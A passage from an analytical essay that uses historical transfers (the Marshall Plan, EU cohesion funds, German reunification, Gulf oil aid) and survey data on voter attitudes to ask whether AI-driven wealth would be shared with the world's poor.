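The support ratio is the average public pension per person over 65, divided by GDP per head. In France, the share of the population over 65 doubled from 8.4 per cent in 1910 to 17.0 per cent in 2010, while the support ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.80. Multiplying the two puts public pension spending at about 0.25 per cent of GDP in 1910 and 13.6 per cent in 2010. If the support ratio had stayed at its 1910 level, ageing would have raised spending to only about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Nearly all the increase came from French governments choosing to provide more generous pensions per old person.

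Lindert also emphasises affinity, meaning how easily those who pay can imagine themselves or their families as recipients. He has found that governments spend less on social programmes where middle incomes are far above those of the poor. Private donors similarly "give heavily to their own socio-economic group" (Lindert 2023).

The makeup of social budgets fits this explanation. In 2010, social spending in the United States was 19.3 per cent of GDP. Health care and old-age benefits accounted for 14.7 percentage points of that, and welfare and family payments for only 0.7. Much of the government redistribution that reassures Scott Alexander is therefore closer to insurance than to generosity, because it pays for things most American voters expect to use, and pensioners have partly paid for their own benefits through earlier contributions.

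Children are a useful test because, like the poor abroad, they cannot vote. Between 1910 and 2010, American public spending on education per school-age child rose from 5 to 27 per cent of GDP per head, while pension spending per old person rose from nothing to 51 per cent. Children gained a lot, presumably because their parents vote, but they gained less than the old.

Poor people abroad can't vote in rich countries, nor can their parents, and few taxpayers in those countries expect to become as poor as they are. Of Lindert's causes of the growth in social spending, only rising income works in their favour, and it explains the least about when that growth happened. Countries with generous welfare states also tend to be generous donors, so domestic programmes need not come at the expense of aid. But the growth of the welfare state is poor evidence for the abundance assumption, because the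 pressures that produced it hardly operate across borders.

### What voters say they want

Poor foreigners cannot vote in rich countries, so what they receive depends on what voters there will accept. Those voters tell researchers they would accept a great deal of sharing.

Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 5,000 Americans and 3,000 people in France, Germany, Spain and Britain in 2023. Their main question was about a Global Climate Scheme, under which the world would cap carbon emissions, sell permits to polluters and pay the proceeds in equal sums to every adult on earth. They explained that the typical person in the respondent's country would lose money, checked that people had understood, and asked for a yes or no. The scheme won support from 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans.

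A tax on millionaires in all countries to finance low-income countries had even more support. Excluding people who were indifferent, 69 per cent of Americans and 84 per cent of Europeans supported it. Including them, 58 and 71 per cent did. In an earlier survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, an outright majority in every country supported the same tax, but the wording was more conditional. According to CNRS News, the money would go to countries "that meet international standards for climate action".

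Support for aid also depends on conditions. Fabre and colleagues told people how much aid their country gives, then found that 62 per cent wanted it to give more and fewer than 16 per cent wanted it to give less. Only 17 per cent wanted an increase without conditions. Of those who attached conditions, 73 per cent wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need, and 48 per cent wanted other rich countries to give more as well, though most of those countries gave less in 2025.

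*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports a newer survey, which asked about "a policy of rich countries contributing 0.5% of their GDP" as aid to governments in poor countries. In OECD countries, 73.5 per cent of respondents were in favour, and 59.5 per cent said they would donate half a per cent of their own income. The paper estimates that ending extreme poverty in 2023 would have cost about 0.45 per cent of the OECD's GDP, so most respondents supported roughly the amount needed. They answered in January and February 2026, just after the record fall in aid.

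### What voters get wrong

Most respondents in the 2023 surveys overestimated how much aid their country gives. The researchers told a random half the true amount, then asked everyone how much aid they would like. Most of the informed group chose at least the true amount, and most of the others chose at least the amount they thought their country already gave. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, cites earlier work with the same pattern in most countries. Overestimating aid therefore does not explain the gap between opinion and policy, although this is a popular explanation.

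People also underestimate how rich they are by world standards, according to two studies that Fabre summarises. Nair (2018) found that Americans placed themselves 27 percentiles too low in the world income distribution, on average, and overestimated the world's median income tenfold, and that these errors reduced their support for aid. Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia (2022) found that Germans placed themselves about 15 percentiles too low. Telling Germans their true position did not change their support for global redistribution, but nine in ten already supported some, which left little room for an increase. Together, the two studies give only weak grounds for expecting people to become more generous once they realise how rich they are.

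### Whether wealth widens concern for strangers

Peter Singer's expanding circle and Benjamin Friedman's theory of growth both suggest that concern for outsiders can widen as societies develop. The best direct measure comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), which surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had to give away $1,000 (or a comparable local sum). They could divide it between two strangers with the same standard of living, one chosen at random from their own country and the other from anywhere in the world.

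In the average country, people gave the foreigner 37.5 per cent, where 50 would be perfectly impartial. That share was unrelated to national income (correlation −0.01). Within countries, people in the top 40 per cent of incomes were slightly less impartial than the rest across all the questions, including some about family, friends and neighbours, but this gap was smaller than the one between men and women. On this evidence, getting richer does not make people or countries more impartial towards foreigners.

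It is not a complete test of either theory. Friedman's argument concerns rising living standards, but Cappelen and colleagues compare income levels at one moment. The question also measures only how people divide money they cannot keep, so someone unwilling to give away any of their own could still score as fully universalist. People who had lived longer under democracy split the money more evenly, even within a single country, which gives Singer some support. The result depends on correcting answers that interviewers or respondents seem to have reversed, and it is not statistically significant in the raw data.

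How strong is the favouritism? Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model in which an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. Its value is w/x, where w is the weight the giver puts on the recipient and x is the recipient's income. Someone who gives $625 to the compatriot and $375 to the foreigner puts about 1.7 times as much weight on the compatriot. Now suppose the compatriot is an American living on $15,000 a year and the foreigner lives on $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. The value of a dollar to the foreigner, relative to the American, is

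(1 ÷ 1,100) ÷ (1.67 ÷ 15,000) ≈ 8

By this giver's own standards, a dollar does about eight times as much good abroad as at home. The model is crude, but such mild favouritism could not justify spending 76 times as much at home.

People seem to apply a different standard to governments. In the same survey, respondents rated whether their national government should focus on helping the poor at home "rather than the poor elsewhere in the world", on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The average answer was about 1.3 among the least impartial respondents and only about 1.7 among the most impartial. This is easy to understand in the many poor countries among the 60 surveyed, but it still suggests that someone can care about foreigners nearly as much as compatriots and think a government's job is to look after compatriots.

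### How much the answers are worth

People can easily tell a pollster they support a policy when they don't, so Fabre and colleagues used a list experiment to test whether respondents were sincere. They asked respondents how many policies on a list they supported, but not which ones. Some lists included the Global Climate Scheme and others did not, so the difference in the average count estimates support for the scheme without anyone having to reveal their opinion of it. Estimated support was 62.4 per cent, against 65.0 per cent when the researchers asked directly. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so people were probably not lying to look good.

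The researchers also told people that the result of a petition for the scheme would go to the head of state's office, then asked whether they would sign it. Support held steady in the United States and fell by 7 percentage points in Europe, to 69 per cent. In a third test, people decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give to a poor person, who was either an African or a fellow citizen. Europeans gave equally to both. Americans gave 3 percentage points less to Africans, a gap that came entirely from Trump voters and people who had not voted.

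These tests rule out dishonesty better than they measure commitment. Nobody had to sign the petition. The lottery used real money, but it had one winner among thousands of entrants, so each answer put a cent or two at stake on average. Support for the scheme was also 11 points lower, at about half, when American respondents first read a list of six drawbacks and three advantages. A real campaign by opponents could lower it more.

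Fabre later surveyed 12,001 people in eleven high-income countries to test another suspicion, that people support global redistribution only because they think it will never happen. He told half of them about real negotiations, such as those over a levy on shipping emissions. They became 7 points more likely to expect large transfers to poor countries, and their support rose by about 1 point instead of falling. The change in expectations was too small to justify a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't support the suspicion.

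The proposals in that survey differ in who would visibly pay, and support drops as the cost gets closer to the respondent.

| Proposal in Fabre's survey | Who would visibly pay | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum 2% tax on billionaires' wealth | Billionaires | 81% |
| At least 0.7% of rich countries' GDP in aid | Taxpayers in general | 70% |
| Extra income tax to reduce poverty in poor countries | The world's top 3% | 64% |
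| Global Climate Scheme, with its personal cost stated | The average respondent | 55% |
| Levy on aviation emissions, raising fares by 30% | Air passengers | 53% |

The figures leave out indifferent answers, except for the Climate Scheme figure, which comes from a yes-or-no question. When Fabre asked people whether their own taxes should go towards solving global problems, 41 per cent agreed and 28 per cent disagreed.

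This pattern is mildly encouraging for sharing AI wealth, because much of that wealth may belong to very few people. Fabre also asked respondents to divide the revenue from a tax on fortunes above $5 million among five uses, one of which was health, education and renewable energy in low-income countries. On average they gave that option 17.5 per cent, and 87 per cent of them gave it something. The same fraction of the $3.4 trillion a year in Sam Altman's proposed fund for American citizens would be almost $600 billion, more than three times all official aid in 2025. But a list of five options encourages people to give each about a fifth, and aid came last of the five. Real budgets are also divided among far more than five claimants, most of which have lobbyists.

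People rarely mention the global poor when they choose the subject themselves. Before respondents knew what the survey was about, Fabre asked some for their main concerns and others for their needs or wishes. Money and the cost of living came up in 31 per cent of the answers, and almost no one wished for global redistribution. Even among people asked to name the greatest injustice, only about 3 per cent mentioned global inequality or hunger in poor countries.

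Fabre thinks this low priority may explain why politicians rarely discuss policies that majorities accept. Another possible reason is that voters and politicians don't know these majorities exist. In his survey, the median respondent underestimated support for the Climate Scheme in their own country by 16 points. Such underestimates probably contribute, but he points out that similar ones have not kept climate policy or national wealth taxes out of politics.

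So voters' unwillingness to share does not look like the obstacle. When Fabre asked people to choose between invented party programmes with randomly selected policies, a promise to cut development aid made a programme 4 points less likely to win their support. Yet most donors cut aid in 2025. Respondents in the experiment had to read the promise alongside a handful of other policies before choosing, but in an election they may never hear of it. Pensioners also complain when a government cuts pensions, whereas the people who lose most from an aid cut live abroad and cannot vote against it.

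## The Marshall Plan and transfers inside the European Union

Rich countries have occasionally sent foreigners a much larger share of their income than they now spend on aid. The best-known case is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States provided about $13.3 billion to 16 countries, nearly all in Western Europe, between 1948 and 1952. That was worth $143 billion in 2017 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). It averaged about 1 per cent of American GDP a year, almost four times the share that today's donors give. The often-quoted figure of 5 per cent comes from dividing the four-year total by a single year's income.

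The effort was largest at the start. The table compares the funds available to the agency that ran the plan with American GDP at the time.

| Period | Funds available | Approximate share of GDP, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 1948 to June 1949 | $6.2 billion | 1.8% |
| July 1949 to June 1950 | $4.1 billion | 1.5% |
| July 1950 to June 1951 | $2.3 billion | 0.7% |

American GDP grew by nearly a fifth in current dollars over these three periods, while the share given to Europe fell by more than half.

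More than 90 per cent of Marshall Plan money was grants, and the rest was loans at 2.5 per cent interest, repayable over up to 35 years. Most of the grants paid for food, fuel, machinery and other goods, largely from the United States. A European importer ordered the goods and paid for them in local currency, and the American government paid the seller in dollars. The importer's payment then went into a fund that the European government could spend on reconstruction with American approval.

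Britain received $3.2 billion and France $2.7 billion, together almost half of the aid that went to individual countries. Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands came next. The plan aimed to restore damaged industrial economies, and poorer countries did not consistently receive more. The Netherlands received about $107 per person over the four years and Turkey, which was much poorer, about $11. Turkey had stayed out of most of the war and had less to rebuild. But Greece, also poor, received over $90 per person while its government was fighting a communist insurgency.

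### How the plan passed Congress

In 1947 Congress looked unlikely to approve anything on this scale. Americans had already paid for about $11 billion in relief to Europe since the war, and they wanted tax cuts and higher wages. President Harry Truman, a Democrat, faced a Republican Congress and an election the next year. Opponents called the plan "money down a rat hole" and calculated that it would cost every American $129. They also said teachers, disabled veterans and the elderly would lose out, an objection that opponents of aid still make.

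The administration responded with what the Congressional Research Service calls a huge public education campaign. Cabinet members toured the country, and a citizens' committee of more than 300 prominent Americans gave speeches, circulated petitions and lobbied Congress. In early autumn only half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those opposed it. By December two-thirds had heard of it and 17 per cent were opposed. Recent surveys find majorities for global redistribution, but it has never had a campaign like this to promote it or an organised one to oppose it.

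Business and farm groups also came to support the plan. A committee of mostly industrialists, led by the commerce secretary, Averell Harriman, concluded that it would be good for American business. Europe was running out of dollars to buy American exports, and the grants would pay for those purchases. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a former isolationist, worked closely with the secretary of state, George Marshall, and kept out amendments that would have restricted the bill.

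The administration found that the communist threat was its most persuasive argument. Communist parties were already strong in France and Italy. In February 1948, shortly before the main debates in Congress, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing. The Senate passed the bill in March by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74.

Congress also limited its commitment by authorising funds one year at a time. European governments had requested $19 billion, and Truman had proposed about $17 billion over four and a quarter years. Congress had to vote again three times, and the programme was due to end in June 1952. These limits probably made the programme easier for sceptics to vote for, since they were not creating a permanent claim on the budget.

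American support for Europe continued in another form. In January 1951 Truman asked for $9.7 billion in foreign economic and military assistance for the following year. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, most of it was for military equipment, and it was intended primarily for countries in the new NATO alliance.

### Point Four

Truman proposed a programme for poor countries while the Marshall Plan was still running. It was called Point Four because he announced it as the fourth point of his inaugural address in January 1949. The programme offered technical assistance, such as advice on farming and public health, to what he called "underdeveloped areas".

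Congress considered the two programmes in the same aid bill in May 1950. Negotiators from the two houses agreed on $2.85 billion for the Marshall Plan's third year and $35 million for Point Four, $10 million less than Truman had requested, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Foreign Aid Bill* (1950). Western Europe was to get 81 times as much as the countries in Point Four. Congress finally appropriated only $29.9 million for Point Four's first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Point Four*.

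Truman defended Point Four with the anti-communist argument that had worked for aid to Europe. In a speech reproduced in Past Daily's *Truman Talks Point 4*, he complained that some critics ridiculed it as a "do-good" measure and warned that without it the West could lose hundreds of millions of people to communism. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, published by the Truman Library (1950), he called it vital to the struggle against communism but conceded that the sum was "relatively small".

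The ratio of 81 to 1 exaggerates the difference somewhat. Experts cost less than machinery, and Europe had the skilled workers and firms to use large amounts of capital quickly. The United States also helped poor countries in other ways, such as transferring $100 million from Marshall Plan funds for India in 1950–51. Point Four grew too, with Congress authorising nearly $400 million over the next three years, according to American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution*, but that total was still far less than Europe had received in any single year.

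Since the donor and the year were the same, American wealth cannot explain the gap. Fear of communism does not fully explain it either, because Truman used it to argue for both programmes. Western Europe also had industries that the Soviet Union might have gained, large markets for American goods, and recent wartime ties to the United States.

### Transfers between EU members

The Marshall Plan lasted about four years. Members of the European Union have transferred money to each other for decades, mostly through farm subsidies and cohesion funds meant to help poorer regions catch up.

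The EU sorts regions by GDP per head. Those below 75 per cent of the EU average receive the most, and the EU pays up to 85 per cent of the cost of projects there, such as roads, railways and business support. National or regional governments pay the rest. Richer regions receive less, and the EU pays a smaller share of their project costs. A separate Cohesion Fund supports countries whose national income per head is below 90 per cent of the EU average.

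The EU's 2021–27 budget allots about €390 billion to cohesion funds, or roughly a third of one per cent of the Union's income each year. That is not much more than the share of income that rich donors give as aid. The countries that pay also get some of the money back, so their net cost is modest. Germany, the largest net contributor, has typically paid 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of its national income into the whole EU budget, after subtracting what it received. In 2024 it gave 0.67 per cent as official aid, although part of that was spent on refugees in Germany.

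For the recipients, though, the sums are large. In 2014, near the peak, net receipts from the EU budget, including farm money, were about 3.5 per cent of national income in Poland and over 5 per cent in Hungary. Poland's cohesion allocation for 2021–27 is about €76 billion, or nearly €300 per person per year. The least developed countries, where incomes are about a twentieth of Poland's, together received less than $28 per person in direct official aid in 2025.

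Self-interest and bargaining power help explain why richer members pay. The poorer members opened their markets to competition from stronger German, French and Dutch firms, and some of the money returns as orders for those firms. Every government must agree to the EU's long-term budget, so recipients can block a deal they dislike. In 1988, as the Community prepared its single market, leaders agreed to double spending on its poorer regions. Spain then pressed for the Cohesion Fund during the negotiations that led to the single currency.

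Poland's accession in 2004 gives some idea of how much EU membership is worth. In the years just before, the EU offered Poland roughly €1 billion a year in pre-accession aid. For 2007–13, its cohesion allocation was about €67 billion, more than nine times as much per year. The richer members' wealth had not grown nearly that much, and Poland was less poor than before. Its greater capacity to spend the money explains some of the increase, but its new vote and its legal right to the funds probably mattered more.

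### The fight over the 2028–34 budget

EU governments are now negotiating their next long-term budget, and a veto does not guarantee recipients the same share as before. Baccini (2026), in *The future of cohesion policy held hostage by EU governments*, describes two camps. Six "frugal" countries, led by Germany, want to cut hundreds of billions of euros from the proposal, while sixteen "friends of cohesion", coordinated by Italy and Spain, want to protect regional and farm spending.

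EU leaders ended a special summit on 26 November 2026 without agreeing on the bloc's next budget. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had proposed €1.582 trillion in 2025 prices, 10.2 per cent less than the European Commission's original plan. El Folio's *La UE no logra acordar su presupuesto y se cita en diciembre* (2026) reports that farming, fisheries and cohesion would receive 42.4 per cent, compared with about 59.1 per cent now, while defence spending would more than triple. The president of the European Parliament said cohesion funding would be €46.2 billion lower than in the current budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament leader warns bloc risking cohesion with deep budget cuts* (2026). Most governments opposed further cuts, and some wanted cohesion money restored. Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December.

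Even the most generous proposal is small relative to the EU's income. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget*, the Parliament wants a total budget of 1.27 per cent of GNI, plus debt repayments. The €274 billion it wants for regional and cohesion funds, excluding the separate social fund, would be about 0.2 per cent of GNI.

EU members have protection that outsiders lack. The Commission's plan guarantees at least €218 billion for less developed regions, according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Cohesion policy, extremely delicate negotiations in Brussels*. A draft described in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council includes European Commission's revisions to national plans* would also stop governments from cutting cohesion money for the least developed regions by more than 25 per cent from one seven-year budget to the next. By comparison, direct aid from donor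 countries to the least developed countries fell by more than 25 per cent in 2025 alone.

Costa's draft of the EU's 2028-2034 budget cuts the Commission's proposal for spending outside the EU by 21 per cent, about twice the percentage cut to the budget as a whole, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). But the Commission had proposed a large increase in that spending, so it could still end up higher than it is now. The deeper cut suggests that money for people outside the EU is easier to cut in negotiations, but it doesn't show that the EU has stopped giving it.

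### German reunification

West Germany's support for the former East Germany is close to the most that a rich democracy has shared with a poorer society. During the 1990s, net public transfers to the east were roughly 4 to 5 per cent of West German GDP each year, at least fifteen times the average share of national income that donor countries give as aid today. The transfers equalled about half of eastern Germany's GDP in 1991 and about a third in the mid-1990s. Large transfers continued for decades afterwards.

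Before reunification, West Germany had sent the East some payments and guaranteed some loans, but nothing on this scale. West German output grew by only about a tenth between 1989 and 1991, but in that time about 16 million East Germans became citizens of the same state.

As citizens, East Germans were entitled to pensions, unemployment benefits and other support under West German law. Much of the money therefore flowed through social insurance, without a separate vote each year on how much to send. East Germans could also vote in national elections from December 1990, and all the main parties wanted their support. National feeling and migration mattered too. Hundreds of thousands of people had moved west in 1989 and 1990, and many West Germans expected more to follow if living standards in the east did not rise.

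It is less clear that taxpayers knowingly accepted the cost. Before the 1990 election, Chancellor Helmut Kohl said reunification would not require higher taxes. His government borrowed heavily and raised social insurance contributions, then introduced a "solidarity surcharge" on income tax in 1991. Voters complained about the surcharge for years, but by then easterners had legal rights to much of the money. Over the same decade, Germany's official aid fell from about 0.42 to 0.27 per cent of national income. The end of the Cold War also reduced aid from other donor countries, so reunification may not have been the main cause of Germany's decline.

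### Whether donor wealth explains the difference

| Transfer | Yearly cost to those who paid | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| West to East Germany, 1990s | 4–5% of West German GDP | Fellow citizens |
| Marshall Plan, 1948–52 | About 1% of American GDP | Allies and trading partners |
| EU cohesion funds, 2021–27 | About 0.3% of EU income, before subtracting what payers get back | Fellow EU members |
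| Official aid, 2025 | 0.26% of donors' income | Mainly countries outside the donor group |
| Point Four, 1950–51 | About 0.01% of American GDP | Poor countries |

Two of these transfers were much larger than aid as a share of the payers' income. EU cohesion funds are not much larger by that measure, but they provide far more per recipient because they go to fewer people.

Donor wealth explains little of this pattern. The United States launched the Marshall Plan when its income per head, adjusted for inflation, was less than a quarter of what it is today. West Germany in 1991 was poorer than the donors that cut their aid in 2025. The recipients' relationship to the donor fits the ranking better. In the German and Polish cases, transfers rose sharply when that relationship changed, while the donors' income changed little. But these are a few famous cases, and closeness is hard to measure separately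 from the generosity it is supposed to explain.

Wealth may still have made the largest transfers possible. In 1948 the United States produced more than a quarter of the world's output and its allies were short of dollars, so only it could have paid for the Marshall Plan. This fits the earlier finding that donors give more when their incomes rise relative to those of other donors. An AI boom concentrated in one country could create a similar income gap. But when the United States last had such a lead, it spent about 1 per cent of its income on its allies and about a hundredth of that on Point Four, its technical aid programme for poor countries.

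## Gulf oil states after 1973

Oil wealth reached the Gulf about as suddenly as many people expect wealth from AI to arrive. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in late 1973, during and after the Arab-Israeli war, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates grew rich within a few years. Producing oil took few workers. The governments owned the revenue outright, so they had no taxpayers to persuade, and the ruling families answered to few voters. For a time, these states gave poorer countries a far larger share of their income than Western aid donors ever have.

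*The role of Arab funds in financing for development* (2015), from the UN commission for the Arab region (ESCWA), reports that in 1973 aid exceeded 12 per cent of national income in the UAE and was about 8.5 per cent in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The World Bank's *Arab Development Assistance* (2010) gives almost the same figures for peak aid but dates them to 1973 in one place and the late 1970s in another, so the exact year is uncertain. Yearly figures for the Arab donors as a group begin in 1975, and these three countries provide more than nine-tenths of the group's aid.

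| Year | Arab donors' aid, % of income | DAC donors' aid, % of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 6.64 | 0.38 |
| 1980 | 2.66 | 0.37 |
| 1985 | 1.58 | 0.35 |
| 1990 | 2.96 | 0.37 |
| 1995 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 2001 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2003 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 2005 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2008 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2011 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

ESCWA calculated both columns itself, so its DAC figures differ slightly from the OECD's.

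The Arab donors gave more than 1 per cent of their income every year from 1975 to 1991. For those 17 years they matched or exceeded the average rate of the Marshall Plan, which lasted four years. Matthew Yglesias's remark that large, sustained transfers to poor countries have little precedent therefore has at least one exception. But the share stayed below 1 per cent for the next two decades, and in 2005 the Arab donors gave a smaller share of their income than the rich democracies did.

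### Why the Gulf gave so much

Much of the money was connected to the conflict with Israel. At a 1974 summit in Rabat, the Arab oil exporters agreed to support Egypt, Jordan and Syria, which bordered Israel and had taken in many Palestinian refugees. At a 1978 summit in Baghdad, they promised $3.5 billion a year to the states on Israel's borders. Egypt was the largest recipient of the 1970s, but the donors cut it off when it made peace with Israel, even though it was still poor.

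Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 again changed which countries received aid. World Bank figures show how much several countries gained or lost.

| Arab aid received, $ billion in 2007 prices | 1973–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 24.6 | Not in top ten | 5.8 |
| Syria | 15.9 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| Jordan | 8.1 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Yemen | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

Total aid fell by about 70 per cent between the 1980s and the 1990s. Jordan and Yemen, which Gulf governments accused of siding with Iraq, lost about 95 per cent of theirs. In 1992 Kuwait's National Assembly decided to withhold aid from countries that had supported Iraq's invasion. Egypt, which had sent troops to help free Kuwait, again became the largest recipient. Loyalty does not fully explain the cuts, because Syria also sent troops and still lost 87 per cent of its aid.

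Small, rich states also had reason to worry about larger, poorer neighbours. Neumayer (2002), in *Arab-Related Bilateral and Multilateral Sources of Development Finance*, describes a long dispute over whether Arab aid expressed solidarity or was meant to buy off countries that might otherwise turn hostile. Kuwait's history makes the second motive plausible. It founded its aid agency in 1961, the year it became independent and Iraq claimed its territory. The Arab donors' combined aid effort also nearly tripled, from 1.01 per cent in 1989 to 2.96 per cent in 1990, the year Iraq invaded Kuwait.

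The donors described their motives differently. *Arab Aid* (1979), an article in the oil company magazine *Aramco World*, quotes an official who called *zakat*, the Muslim duty to give to the less fortunate, part of "our whole psychology", though not the main reason for the aid. Nasser al-Nowais, who ran Abu Dhabi's aid fund and was born in a mud house, said that life without streets or schools was "still very fresh in our minds" and that people there felt a duty to help now that they could. Abdlatif Al-Hamad, the head of the Kuwait Fund, said he had needed a map to find the Maldives before lending to them.

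Both accounts have some support. Neumayer found that poorer countries were more likely to receive some Arab aid, but that poverty did not affect how much they got. Donors favoured Arab and Muslim countries, countries without diplomatic relations with Israel, and those that voted with Saudi Arabia at the United Nations. In later work cited by the World Bank, he estimated that a typical Arab recipient got 22 times as much direct aid from these governments as a typical non-Arab one.

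Even so, Arab governments gave the poorest countries a larger share of their income than the rich democracies did. According to Neumayer's figures, the least developed countries received 20 per cent of Arab aid in 1980–84 and 24 per cent of the democracies' aid. Because the Arab donors gave much more aid relative to their income, this came to roughly 0.37 per cent of their income, compared with 0.09 per cent for the democracies. Some of these very poor countries, such as Yemen and Sudan, were Arab.

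The windfall also hurt poor countries that imported oil, because they had to pay the higher price. Arab governments set up a special fund for Africa in 1973, partly to help with these bills, but it lent only $214 million in total. Some critics argued that higher oil prices cost developing countries more than they gained from total Arab aid. That may well be true of countries outside the favoured group, but it can hardly be true of Egypt or Jordan.

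### How the Kuwait Fund works

The Kuwait Fund for Arab Economic Development became the model for similar bodies in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, and for several that Arab or Muslim states own jointly. At first it lent only to Arab countries, but since 1974 it has been able to lend to any developing country.

A government asks the fund to finance a project, typically a road, power station or irrigation scheme. The fund's staff assess whether the project is feasible and worth its cost, then offer a long-term, low-interest loan. In the 1970s, Arab lenders charged as little as half a per cent, waited up to ten years for the first repayment and allowed up to fifty years for the last. They paid contractors directly as the work progressed. Repayments help finance new loans.

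Large projects usually have several lenders, and since 1975 a Coordination Group has let one of them prepare and supervise the work for the rest. Four Gulf donors and the Arab Bank for Economic Development in Africa, for example, together committed $60 million to a $142 million dam in Mali. The Arab funds have generally let borrowers buy from any country and have not demanded policy reforms in return. Neumayer notes that letting borrowers buy from any country has a less flattering explanation, since the Gulf states made almost nothing for them to buy.

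These bodies have lasted better than the government grants. The World Bank found that their annual commitments grew by 4.4 per cent a year after inflation between 1990 and 2008. They had their own capital, so they did not depend on rulers to renew a budget every year.

But they lend most of their money, and in 1995–99 the jointly owned agencies received more in repayments than they paid out in new aid. By the end of 2007 only 2.1 per cent of Arab lending had gone to health. The national funds also handled only a small part of the aid when giving was most generous. In 1980–84 the Saudi fund provided about 6 per cent of Saudi Arabia's aid and the Kuwait Fund about 30 per cent of Kuwait's. Most of the rest came from finance ministries or from what Neumayer calls "more or less secret funds" controlled by the ruling families.

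### Why giving fell

Oil income collapsed in the 1980s. By the end of the decade, the Saudi government's debt was nearly as large as the country's annual output, and the Gulf states were still paying for welfare programmes they had created during the boom. Giving would have fallen even if rulers had been as willing to share as before, so the decline does not refute the idea that wealth makes countries generous.

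The earlier fall is harder to explain in that way. Between 1975 and 1980 the Arab donors' effort dropped from 6.64 to 2.66 per cent, even though oil prices rose and aid was nearing its 1981 peak of $22 billion (in 2007 prices). Income grew much faster than giving, so the income elasticity of giving was well below 1 during the boom. Early income figures for these countries are unreliable, but that alone cannot explain so large a fall.

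Neumayer tried to separate the effect of oil from everything else, using data for 1971 to 1997. His equation for aid effort is, in simplified form:

ln(aid effort) = 0.475 × ln(oil and gas income) − 0.284 × ln(income per head) − 0.427 × (1 after the Gulf War, otherwise 0) − 0.078 × year + constant

The first term means that when oil and gas income doubles, the share given rises by about 39 per cent (2^0.475 ≈ 1.39). The effects of income per head and the Gulf War are not statistically significant. The last term means that the share falls by about 7.5 per cent a year if everything else in the equation stays the same, so it halves roughly every nine years. About four years of this decline cancel the gain from doubling oil and gas income.

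Neumayer attributes the downward trend to growing "aid fatigue". It may also reflect rising domestic spending, repayments on old loans or anything else that changed steadily over the period, and 27 yearly observations are not enough to distinguish between these causes. Al-Nowais's remark suggests that people may have given because they remembered being poor, a motive that would weaken as a generation grew up without that memory. Giving would also decline if, as Benjamin Friedman argues, people get used to their wealth.

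In a second equation, for the amount of aid, a 1% rise in oil and gas income is associated with a 0.8% rise in aid. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, which is consistent with donors sharing a constant fraction of each new dollar of oil money. However, the link looks this close only after allowing for the downward trend.

### The boom of 2003–08

Oil prices rose again after 2003, and by 2008 a barrel cost about as much as in 1980, adjusted for inflation. Arab aid effort in 2008 was 0.50 per cent, less than a fifth of its 1980 level. Effort rose during the boom if measured from 2001, when it was 0.36 per cent, but fell if measured from 2003, when it was 0.83 per cent.

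Population growth explains part of the fall in aid. Saudi oil export revenue fell from $22,589 per head in 1980 to $4,564 in 2004, according to the World Bank, though this overstates the loss to citizens because the population includes many foreign workers. The rise in oil prices to 2008 would have brought revenue per head back to about half its 1980 level. Yet Saudi aid fell much further, from an average of 4.63 per cent of income in 1980–84 to 0.87 per cent in 2008–10.

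Domestic spending cannot account for the rest, at least in Saudi Arabia. The government's budget surplus grew from 10 per cent of GDP in 2004 to 33 per cent in 2008, and its debt fell from 65 to 16 per cent. Official reserves rose from $84 billion to $424 billion, an average of $85 billion a year. That was about 14 times what Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE together gave in aid in 2008, their peak year for aid during the boom. The Saudi government could have given far more without cutting domestic spending.

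Kuwait and the UAE put much of their surplus into sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). A Kuwaiti law of 1976 set aside a tenth of state revenue each year for future generations. Saving was sensible after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, and oil will not last forever. But it also changed the politics of sharing a windfall, because money given to foreigners would now come out of a surplus promised to future citizens.

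Unreported aid makes the recorded decline look worse than it was. Rouis reports in *Arab Donors’ Early Response to the Arab Spring* that for years the official figures for the UAE covered only the Abu Dhabi Fund, which provided about a quarter of the country's aid. When the UAE sent fuller records, its total for 2001–10 tripled. Even with the revised figures, the three main donors gave only 0.47 per cent of their combined income in 2005–07 and 0.56 per cent in 2008–10. These shares are higher than ESCWA's, which also cover some smaller Arab donors. To match 1980, the true share for 2005–07 would have to be more than five times the revised one. Gulf governments also gave secretly in the 1970s, so the earlier figures are probably too low as well.

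The donors' security had changed too. Egypt and Jordan had made peace with Israel, and an American-led army had driven Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Several countries that had received Gulf money for years had failed to take Kuwait's side. Gulf rulers may reasonably have concluded that American protection was worth more than their neighbours' gratitude. No one has tested this explanation against the others, but it would explain why giving did not recover when oil money returned after 2003.

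### From the Arab uprisings to the Iran war

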